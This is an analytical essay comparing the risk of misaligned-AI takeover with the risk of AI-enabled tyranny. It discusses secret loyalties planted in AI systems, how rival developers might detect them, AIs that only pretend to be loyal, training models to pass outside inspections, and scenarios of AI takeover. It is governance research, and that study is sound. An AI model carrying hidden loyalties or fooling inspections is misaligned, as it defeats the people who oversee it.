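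Companies that compete for customers also have a reason to offer their best models to everyone, including judges, journalists and opposition parties, while a developer with no competitors could more easily keep its best models to itself. When several companies have similarly capable models, anyone who tried to use AI to seize power would face opponents with AI almost as good.

A simple calculation shows how valuable detection by rivals might be. Suppose one company has inserted a secret loyalty into its AI, and each outside developer has a 50 percent chance of detecting it. A single outside developer would miss it half the time. Four working independently would all miss it only about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625).

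But developers who use similar methods may miss the same things. Suppose a quarter of secret loyalties are undetectable with any developer's methods. Each developer must then detect two-thirds of the rest to keep its overall chance of detection at 50 percent. The chance that four developers all miss a secret loyalty is 0.25 + 0.75 × (1/3)⁴, or about 26 percent. The table shows the chance that every developer misses a secret loyalty when each has a 50 percent chance of detecting it.

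| Share that nobody can detect | One outside developer | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 28% | 14% | 10% |
| 25% | 50% | 33% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 42% | 40% | 40% |

Adding developers can't reduce the chance of a miss below the share of cases that nobody can detect. If that share is even 10 percent, going from four outside developers to eight helps much less than going from one to four. Using different detection methods would help more than adding another company that uses the same ones.

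Today's developers may not be independent of one another. They train similar models in similar ways, and some depend on each other for computing power. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, and that SpaceX has rented computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Google and SpaceX also build competing models. A company might hesitate to accuse its own supplier of treason. Forethought adds that buying weapons from several manufacturers gives little protection if they all use the same AI to design the weapons, since one secret loyalty or software flaw could affect every weapon.

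Having more developers also means more people who might try to tamper. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of inserting a secret loyalty. With a single developer and no effective outside inspection, the chance of an undetected loyalty is 2 percent. With five developers who check each other independently, that chance falls to about 0.6 percent. But if a quarter of such loyalties are undetectable, it is about 2.5 percent, slightly higher than with one developer.

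A loyalty in the AI of one of five companies would at least affect fewer systems. But Davidson thinks that control of 10 percent of an automated military could be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A coup would be much less certain to succeed if another company's AI ran half the military and was ready to resist. Splitting military contracts among several suppliers may therefore do little good unless someone decides in advance what the other systems should do when one attempts a coup.

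### How power could concentrate without a merger

Competition between developers may not last even if governments leave them alone, partly because frontier AI is becoming so expensive. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate of $480 million for training xAI's Grok 4, the most expensive model until then. Total spending on compute is much higher, because companies also pay for experiments and for running their products. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year, and according to Epoch AI, it has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Few organizations can afford this. Forethought compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, because building a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap.

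A financial crash could also reduce the number of competitors. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first.

The supply of AI chips and computing power is already highly concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* shows that Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*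 that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China.

The developers are less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, which was fifth. By these estimates, no developer was far ahead of all the others.

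Automated AI research could change this quickly. Suppose that AI makes research ten times faster, and that one company reaches this point three months before its closest rival. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as used to take 30 months. Delays in releasing models would also matter more. A model that a company kept to itself for six months could be five years ahead of what the public had, at the old pace of research.

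Power may also become more concentrated inside each company, which a count of companies would not show. Many employees can currently use powerful models with few safeguards, because they need them for their work. Forethought expects companies to restrict access as models become more dangerous, which is sensible protection against misuse. But a chief executive could demand an exemption, and so could a head of state, citing national security. If AI then replaced most of the researchers, a few executives might be the only people who used the best models or knew how good they were. An industry with five companies could then have as few as five people able to misuse its most capable AI.

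### Could a company overpower a state?

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months might make a company more powerful than a government. Her argument starts with the need for AI in defense. Software developers already need AI to find and fix security flaws before someone else's AI exploits them. Police, auditors and armies may soon need it to deal with automated fraud, propaganda and drones. This is manageable if several companies sell AI of similar quality, as they do now.

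The danger arises if AI begins to improve itself quickly and the leading company's models become much better than everyone else's. Protecting people from that company's AI would then require using the same company's AI. If the government bought it, the police and the military would depend on a system that might be loyal to the company's chief executive. If the company refused to sell, it might use its AI to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a small lead would quickly build vastly more powerful AI than its competitors, but says this depends heavily on how fast AI improves itself.

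It seems less certain that a company with better AI would become more powerful than a state. A government can send police to the company's data centers and staff, and many companies don't own the chips they use. A company would have to turn its technical lead into physical power before the government noticed and intervened. This might be possible if progress were very fast and secret, or if the government depended so heavily on the company that shutting it down would leave the country defenseless.

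Cotra notes that keeping several companies evenly matched would limit any one company's power, but would also leave them less time to work on safety. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law, with a third party checking compliance.

### Companies and heads of state

Companies and heads of state would face different obstacles to seizing power. A company has access to its own best models from the start, but it has no army and no legal claim to rule, so it would probably have to rely on secret loyalties, hacking or weapons built in secret. A head of state already commands an army and can present AI that is openly loyal to them as a normal extension of that authority. But they would first have to get control of the AI, and other politicians could notice and object.

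Company-led power grabs have little historical precedent. American fruit companies helped arrange coups in poor countries, but Davidson doesn't know of any case in which an arms manufacturer used its own weapons to seize power. Manufacturers have needed soldiers to operate their weapons, and several manufacturers would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company wouldn't have to conspire with competitors. Executive coups have happened more recently. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades before its leaders gradually removed the checks on their power.

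The number of developers probably matters much more for company-led power grabs than for government-led ones. Five companies can watch each other, but a president with enough legal authority could order all five to supply AI without safeguards. Davidson thinks a few competing companies might struggle to refuse. Having several companies could still help if one refused and publicly explained why, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. A government-run project might have nobody who could do that. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to seize it.

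Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States in which people still vote, and the candidate who offers them the most material benefits wins. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone believes. Citizens go along with this because they are getting richer. Unlike in a power grab, nobody openly breaks the law, but most people could end up with almost as little influence as they would after one. An estimate of the chance of a coup would not include this scenario.

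### Why it might not happen

The strongest reason for doubt is that most powerful people would lose from a power grab. Legislators, judges, generals, investors and the heads of other companies all have influence that a new ruler might take away. Even the ruler's allies would have reason to worry, because AI could replace them once they had helped. 80,000 Hours expects that people who have power today will try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

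That condition may not hold. Each step toward a power grab could look reasonable, such as buying military robots during a crisis or restricting access to a dangerous model. Events could also move too fast for legislatures and courts, and officials might rely on advice from AI supplied by the company they should worry about.

People with a shared interest in resisting can also fail to act together. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and many powerful people must have lost out from them. In Singh's account, officers go along with a coup they dislike because they think everyone else supports it. Elite resistance therefore seems likely to work against a slow, visible power grab, but much less likely to work against a sudden one. It would work best if several groups knew what the leading AI could do and had agreed in advance on when to intervene.

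Some doubts are about the technology. AI progress might slow before any company gains a large lead, or better ways of using existing models might let more companies compete. In one survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI, though the survey predates the rapid advances of 2026. Secret loyalties might also be easy to find. Militaries already look for foreign sabotage, and the same inspections could reveal sabotage by an American company.

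Fear of misalignment could deter plotters too. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Davidson that a company able to create a secretly loyal AI should worry that the AI was only pretending to be loyal. Davidson was not convinced, arguing that the company could train the AI to pass outside inspections while keeping its own, better tests secret from it. He expects people to be able to train secret loyalties before an AI could hide its own goals unaided, because a large team of AIs could spend months working out how to fool each test. He accepted that plotters might have to spread their AI through the military faster than they otherwise would, which would make a cautious company hesitate. A reckless one might go ahead, and if it had misjudged the AI's loyalty, a human power grab could turn into an AI takeover.

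### Putting a number on it

Few people have published a probability for any of this. In August 2025, Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10 percent, about the same as his estimate for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up." He gave no time frame. He thinks the risk is higher in countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers already have few checks on their power.

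Davidson reached his 10 percent estimate by separating the steps he expects from those he considers uncertain. He thinks it likely that only a few companies will build superintelligence and that their leaders will use AI to increase their influence at least a little. He is less sure that anyone would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that it would work. If each of these two uncertain steps had a 40 percent chance, the chance of both would be 16 percent, which he considered roughly in line with his estimate. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or the executive branch could do it.

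80,000 Hours does not estimate the overall probability of extreme power concentration, saying only that it is high enough to be very concerning. For one of the conditions, it cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. Such a weapon would be far less capable than the robot soldiers in Forethought's scenarios, so the forecast is little help in estimating how soon a leader could do without human troops.

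To estimate what concentration adds, one could start by dividing Davidson's 10 percent between the two kinds of power grab. Suppose, for illustration, that with several competing developers, company-led and state-led grabs each have a 5 percent chance. If having only one developer triples the first figure and leaves the second unchanged, the total rises to about 20 percent. If competing developers share so many weaknesses that they were never much of a check on one another, the total might hardly change. If concentration also makes it easier for a president to take control of the AI, the total could rise well above 20 percent.

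These are probabilities of a successful power grab, and some of the resulting regimes would fall before they became lasting tyrannies. If half of them lasted, a 20 percent chance of a power grab would mean a 10 percent chance of lasting tyranny. The fraction that lasted could also depend on concentration, because a ruler who controlled the only advanced AI would be harder to remove than one whose opponents had AI of their own.

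## Weighing one risk against the other

If merging AI developers lowers the risk of takeover but raises the risk of tyranny, whether to merge them depends on how much each risk changes and how bad each outcome would be. One way to combine these factors is to compare the expected harm of each way of organizing AI development. This is the probability of takeover times the badness of takeover, plus the probability of tyranny times the badness of tyranny. If these two risks were all that mattered, the option with the lower total would be better.

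Comparing the two risks requires only a judgment of how bad one outcome is relative to the other. Let the harm from a lasting tyranny be 1 and the harm from a takeover be w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several competing projects carry a 12 percent risk of takeover and a 5 percent risk of tyranny, while a single project carries an 8 percent risk of takeover and a 12 percent risk of tyranny. Expected harm is then 0.12w + 0.05 with several projects and 0.08w + 0.12 with one. The single project is better if 0.04w is more than 0.07, so takeover has to be more than 1.75 times as bad as tyranny. If merging the projects cuts the takeover risk only to 11 percent, the threshold rises to 0.07/0.01, or 7.

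The break-even weight is always the added risk of tyranny divided by the reduction in takeover risk. The table gives expected harm on a scale where a 100% chance of tyranny scores 100.

| Takeover is this many times as bad as tyranny | Several projects | One project, 8% takeover risk | One project, 11% takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| 1.75 | 26 | 26 | 31 |
| 3 | 41 | 36 | 45 |
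| 7 | 89 | 68 | 89 |
| 10 | 125 | 92 | 122 |

People who think a misaligned AI would leave nothing of value will choose a high w, while people who fear a cruel and permanent dictatorship more than extinction will choose one below 1. But even someone who is sure of their values may not get a clear answer. At w = 3, the merger is a good idea if it cuts the takeover risk to 8 percent and a bad one if it cuts it to 11, and nobody can currently estimate that risk to within three percentage points. Someone who finds the two figures equally likely should average them first. The expected reduction is then 2.5 points and the threshold is 7/2.5, or 2.8. (Averaging the two thresholds instead would give about 4.4, which is wrong.)

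Other assumptions make a merger look much better. If merging cuts the takeover risk from 19 to 5 percent, as in the earlier example of three hurried companies, and raises the risk of lasting tyranny from 5 to 10 percent, it is the better choice unless tyranny is more than 2.8 times as bad as takeover. But if merging doesn't reduce the takeover risk, no value of w can justify it.

The probability and the badness also have to be for the same event. Multiplying the probability of any successful coup by the badness of permanent world tyranny overstates the case against merging.

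### Why the two risks are not independent

The calculation takes each probability as given, but a change in one will often change the other. The simplest reason is that a misaligned AI and a human dictator can't both end up in charge. If 10 percent of futures without a takeover end in tyranny, cutting the takeover risk from 12 to 8 percent raises the risk of tyranny only from 8.8 to 9.2 percent. But for someone who thinks the cut would be from 60 to 20 percent, the risk of tyranny doubles from 4 to 8 percent.

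Alignment connects the two risks more closely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes an apparent dilemma. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what some group of people want, and those people could use it to subjugate everyone else. Solving alignment makes this second danger possible, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that pursues its own goals. The paper's category of misuse is wider than tyranny and includes, for example, getting an AI's help with a biological weapon.

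The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that this tradeoff follows from the definition of alignment. A completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so they can use it to dominate other people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it depends on whose goals the AI shares. If it is aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders whose interests it ignores. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over without being obedient enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Or its goals might match its operators' goals today but not change when theirs do. That would make it less useful for a long conspiracy, though it might later become misaligned. So they conclude that the tradeoff is not inevitable. Partial alignment could also leave both risks high, with an AI obedient enough to help someone cause a catastrophe but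 still likely to take over.

In practice, they think current methods probably create a tradeoff. Developers commonly train a model by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. The same method works with bad preferences, so a developer could use it to make a well-behaved model behave badly. Many safety researchers also want AI that lets people correct its goals, because developers may get those goals wrong at first. But an AI that accepts any correction from whoever is in charge would also accept an order to help with a coup. An AI that resisted such orders would be safer in a dictator's hands but more dangerous if its own goals were bad.

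The 8 and 12 percent in the invented example could therefore have the same cause. A merged project might use its extra time to make its AI follow instructions more reliably, which would reduce the takeover risk but also give the project's directors a better tool for seizing power. If it instead spent the time training an AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, it might reduce both risks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about changes in how society manages AI. They expect less racing, outside risk assessments and clearer liability for harm to reduce both risks. If they are right about racing, the benefit of a merger comes from slowing the race, while the added risk of tyranny comes from putting one group in charge. Slowing the race without putting one group in charge would then bring the same benefit with less added risk of tyranny. They also argue that institutions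 have more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover, since no social arrangement could restrain a sufficiently powerful AI that had already set out to disempower humanity. This suggests that the tyranny figure for a merged project depends more on the project's design, and the takeover figure more on whether its technical work succeeds.

A person who uses AI to seize power also makes an AI takeover easier. Most people would oppose the plan, so the plotter can't rely on them to supervise the AI. The plotter has to give the AI access to weapons and computer systems while keeping auditors away from it. If the AI turns out to have goals of its own, the people most likely to notice will have had no access to it.

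This changes the calculation. Suppose a quarter of the power grabs in the invented example end with the AI in control. With one project, three percentage points move from tyranny to takeover, so the risk of takeover becomes 11 percent and the risk of tyranny 9 percent. With several projects, only 1.25 points move, so takeover becomes 13.25 percent and tyranny 3.75 percent. The break-even weight rises from 1.75 to about 2.3. Concentration looks worse because some of the extra power grabs end in AI takeover, which concentration was meant to prevent.

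On the other hand, a successful coup could end the domestic race. If takeover is ten times as bad as tyranny, a coup that lowered the chance of takeover by more than 10 percentage points would reduce expected harm. But an AI that could have kept power and instead handed it to the plotter was probably well aligned, so takeover was already unlikely and the tyranny mostly replaces futures that would have gone well. This reply is weaker if the AI is only using the plotter as a temporary figurehead.

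### What surveys of experts found

Surveys can provide rough starting figures, although they haven't measured how a merger would change either risk. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, whose mean beforehand was 50.5 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so the difference mainly shows that estimates vary with who is asked.

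Other public estimates combine the two risks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. His estimate covers both failures of the AI itself and harm that people, organizations or states might do with it. A combined figure of, say, 20 percent is little help in judging a merger, because a merger could reduce much more risk if 15 of the 20 points are takeover than if 15 are tyranny.

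In a more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about the two risks separately. The 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. After each round, they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They gave power centralization an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new precautions, and AI misalignment about 17 percent. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figures fell to 11 and 9 percent. When each expert picked the three most worrying risks, 23.5 percent included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent.

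These figures should not go straight into the calculation. More than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy each counted as a catastrophe. The power centralization category also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An AI monopoly that did enough economic damage could therefore count as a catastrophe without anyone seizing power, and a misaligned AI could count as one without taking over.

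The experts also rated only risks they knew about, and people may specialize in a risk because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. In one forecasting tournament, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3 percent.

The similarity of the two figures is more informative than their size. The 95 percent confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12 to 25 percent, so the one-point difference between its estimate and the one for misalignment is not meaningful. These experts, at least, did not think either danger was so unlikely compared with the other that one could safely ignore it.

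### How verdicts follow from estimates of takeover

Suppose everyone agrees that merging would cut the risk of takeover by a third and raise the risk of tyranny by seven percentage points. Someone who starts from a 5 percent takeover risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey, expects the merger to reduce that risk by 1.7 points, so takeover must be at least 4.2 times as bad as tyranny to justify it. The threshold falls to 1.3 for someone who starts from the mean answer, 16.2 percent. It falls to about 0.4 for someone who starts from the Harvard audience's 50.5 percent, so the merger is better even if tyranny is twice as bad as takeover. People with the same values and the same view of mergers can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they start from different estimates of takeover risk.

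But someone who starts at 50 percent would still face a 34 percent risk of takeover after the merger, which is a good reason to look for another option. That is roughly the position of Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about misaligned AI, and they regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They compare four scenarios:

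- **Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then use it.
- **US national project:** the US government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light touch:** private companies continue with little government intervention, much as they did in 2025.
- **Threat of sabotage:** great powers keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

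They rate each scenario as low, mid or high on four risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

By these ratings, moving from private companies to a national project lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risks of war and lock-in. The risk of loss of control is rated "high" in both scenarios, though it could still differ between them by 20 percentage points. The national project being rated is racing to gain a decisive strategic advantage over China, so the rating is also weak evidence about a merged project that could move more slowly.

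Barnett and Scher say the ratings are their own analysis and follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. They didn't use a model or a survey. The halt rates well partly because they define it as one that countries coordinate and enforce, and they list the difficulty of achieving it as a separate drawback. They rate its lock-in risk as mid and acknowledge that the power to shut down AI could be abused for authoritarian ends.

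They also list the assumptions that others might dispute. They assume that alignment is hard, that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and that defenses will often fail against weapons developed with AI. They also assume that it hardly matters whether the United States or China builds superintelligence first, because it would probably be misaligned either way. A reader who expects alignment to be manageable would lower the risk ratings in the first column for every scenario, which would make the other three columns matter more. The halt would still rate at least as well as the other scenarios on every risk, but its much smaller advantage would have to be weighed against its difficulty and the benefits of AI that it delays.

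More optimistic writers reach different conclusions for similar reasons. Barak, who is fairly hopeful about alignment, favors wide access to strong models. Davidson considers takeover and an AI-enabled coup about equally likely, so his answer must depend on how much merging AI projects would change each risk. Forethought analyzed a single Western project and came out tentatively against it.

### The case for concentration as the least bad option

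Most people who want fewer developers see concentrated power as a drawback worth accepting for safer AI. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) argues that the drawback may be smaller than it looks (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Herd assumes that the first very powerful AIs will follow instructions, so the main question is whose. Herd thinks that giving such AIs to many people would be more dangerous than giving them to one person or a small group.

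Spreading AI among many owners is unstable because an AI that can improve itself and invent weapons gives its owner power that can grow, unlike a gun. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but the first to attack probably wins, by hiding while their AI rapidly improves itself and its weapons. Peace then depends on the least scrupulous owner. Defenders would have to be able to stop every kind of attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, or someone would have to watch everyone closely enough to prevent attacks. Whoever did the watching would have the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid.

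Herd also expects a completely secure ruler to be better than history suggests. Past rulers faced rivals who might kill them, needed their subjects' labor and got bad information from frightened subordinates. One Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production later collapsed. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Since most people have more goodwill than malice, Herd gives a 90 to 99 percent chance that one person's lasting control of superintelligence would turn out well, but calls such guesses unreliable.

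This claim about rulers greatly changes the calculation. If only one tyranny in ten is bad, the average tyranny is a tenth as harmful as a bad one, so someone who considered a bad tyranny exactly as harmful as a takeover would set w at 10 instead of 1. In the invented example, the single project would win even if it reduced the takeover risk by only one percentage point. The argument about instability doesn't depend on this optimism about rulers, but the case for a single ruler is much weaker without it.

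Herd developed the argument in a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, published as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). cousin_it replies that people have usually fared worse under less accountable rulers. Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, although his temperament was the same in both cases. A ruler who doesn't need people's labor has less reason to exploit them, but also less reason to keep them around, and could prefer to create new beings instead. An honest AI advisor might help, but rulers tend to want advisors who agree with them. If several such rulers compete, those who spend the least on ordinary people are likely to win.

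Readers of the two posts raised other objections. One doubted that a life of comfort leads to moral growth, and imagined giving a three-year-old an AI that grants every wish. Another pointed out that hurting people for a small profit is what we normally mean by evil, so having something to gain doesn't excuse past rulers. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could produce almost anything. That removes one motive for cruelty, but ideology, spite and the desire for admiration would remain.

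cousin_it also rejects the argument about instability, because defenders' technology improves too. Someone else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Herd's side of the debate has the better of this point for the most extreme technology, since a single weapon with no defense would be enough for disaster. cousin_it accepts that such a weapon might exist, but considers the danger from an all-powerful ruler much more certain. Which of them is right depends largely on whether defense can keep up in fields such as biology, where self-replicating weapons might spread before anyone has a cure.

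The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would prefer not to build superintelligence, or to build one that acts on good values instead of obeying a particular person. Herd also supports wide access to near-term AI, including open models, until it could threaten humanity's existence. Without a serious risk of misalignment, Herd would be undecided between concentration and wide access, so Herd's conclusion also depends on the estimate of takeover risk.

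Their debate compares a single ruler with a world in which many people have extremely powerful AI, not one American project with five. Herd expects a few closely matched rivals to be unstable too, because the leader would sabotage the others. But five companies in one country answer to a government that can punish such an attack, which the players in Herd's prisoner's dilemma do not. The argument applies to domestic companies only if their AI becomes too powerful for the government to police. It applies sooner to the United States and China, which have no government above them.

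## Judging a single national project

No government has authority over both the United States and China, so supporters of a single American AI project usually present it as a way to beat China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known proposal in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress will spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers will move to a secure site. The researchers might not become government employees. He expects the arrangement to be more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies.

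He thinks security alone would justify the project, because no private company could protect its model weights if stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. He also thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that elected officials should command such a technology as they command the military. A merged project, he argues, could use part of its lead over China to solve safety problems, while separate labs would have to agree to slow down together. He doubts that regulation could achieve the same thing, because officials might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run over ambiguous test results, just as spies reported that China had stolen the weights.

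Aschenbrenner is confident that startups would handle this worse than the government, but not that the government would handle it well. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, since the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president. He expects companies to sell civilian versions later, much as Boeing went from building bombers to the 707.

Five months after his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar call. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating," which would move the project's orders ahead of other customers'. The recommendation doesn't mention merging the companies. They could keep racing each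 other with public money, so the plan might intensify the race with China without ending the one at home. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the call for a race rested on "threadbare evidence."

Neither plan has come about. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones were holding up but most of the political ones were not. The labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions, and export controls had loosened. But some of the deadlines run to 2028, so it is too early to call the central prediction wrong.

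More recent proposals are mainly about ownership. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested that leading AI companies give US funds 5 percent of their equity. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes furthest. Part-ownership would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps some authority, but five companies with the same shareholder could still race each other. Adam Thierer objects to all such plans in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition now makes those choices better. Losing that advantage would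 do serious economic harm, but someone worried about takeover might not mind if AI improved more slowly.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

Nuclear weapons have become the standard comparison for AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Aschenbrenner uses the comparison to make his best argument against relying on rival companies to check one another. He argues that Americans limit the government's nuclear power through courts, laws, elections and generals who would refuse illegal orders, not by letting private companies have their own arsenals. These institutions have lasted for centuries, he says, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested.

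But Gibbons points out that the US president can order a nuclear launch alone, that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with this, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. She also worries that the heads of AI companies can decide alone to release a model. A national project might just move that decision from a chief executive to a president.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves out that AI could replace the soldiers and officials a tyrant needs. A president with nuclear weapons still depends on these people, including the generals who Aschenbrenner hopes would refuse illegal orders. His argument from long-standing institutions works only if the project leaves them in place, or if its AI would refuse such orders too.

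### What a merger would change at home

The most detailed analysis of the question is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Hadshar and Davidson. They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and the government could instead regulate separate companies to stop them from cutting corners. The right comparison is therefore between a merger and the best regulation that is likely to pass. In the earlier example, a merger cut the takeover risk from 19 to 5 percent. If regulation alone would have cut it to 10 percent, a merger would remove only 5 percentage points more than regulation.

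They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the rivals who might expose a secret loyalty or sell comparable AI to everyone else. It would also bring the project closer to the government, since a single project would not have to share the president's attention the way five companies do. The project would get more help from the state, and each would be less able to check the other.

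Careful design could limit this. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying, buying advertising or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be weaker than real competition, because only a rule would stop a monopoly from keeping its best model to itself, and the monopoly may have the influence to get that rule changed. They say they have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

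The effect on theft is harder to judge. A single project would have fewer security systems to break into and more help from the intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and with more effort. Merging companies also wouldn't remove weak points that grow with a project's size, such as buildings and employees. A merged project would have to protect everything covered in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025): data centers, hardware and software supply chains, energy and staff.

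Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and think the companies could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that private labs are vulnerable, but a merger would not quickly solve the problem, and the government could start protecting several companies now. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China. If so, a merger helps more against misuse by terrorists or small states than in the race between great powers.

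China can also learn from American models without stealing their weights. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer with ordinary access to a model can do this by collecting its answers and training another model on them. A national project could prevent this by refusing to sell its best models, but that would also deny them to anyone trying to check the project's power.

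### Would a merger lengthen the lead over China?

A merger could reduce the risk of takeover mainly by giving the United States more time to be careful. If pooled computing power let the merged project move faster, it could reach a dangerous level of capability well ahead of China, then stop and work on safety. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the five American developers with the most compute together had about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. They used much of it to serve customers and some to repeat each other's research.

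Hadshar and Davidson list several reasons the lead might not grow. A merged project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

Much depends on China's response. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that American companies are 24 months from a dangerous level of capability and China is 8 months behind them.

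| | US arrives (months) | China arrives (months) | US lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| Merger makes US 25% faster, China doesn't respond | 19.2 | 32 | 12.8 |
| Same merger, China becomes 10% faster | 19.2 | 29.1 | 9.9 |
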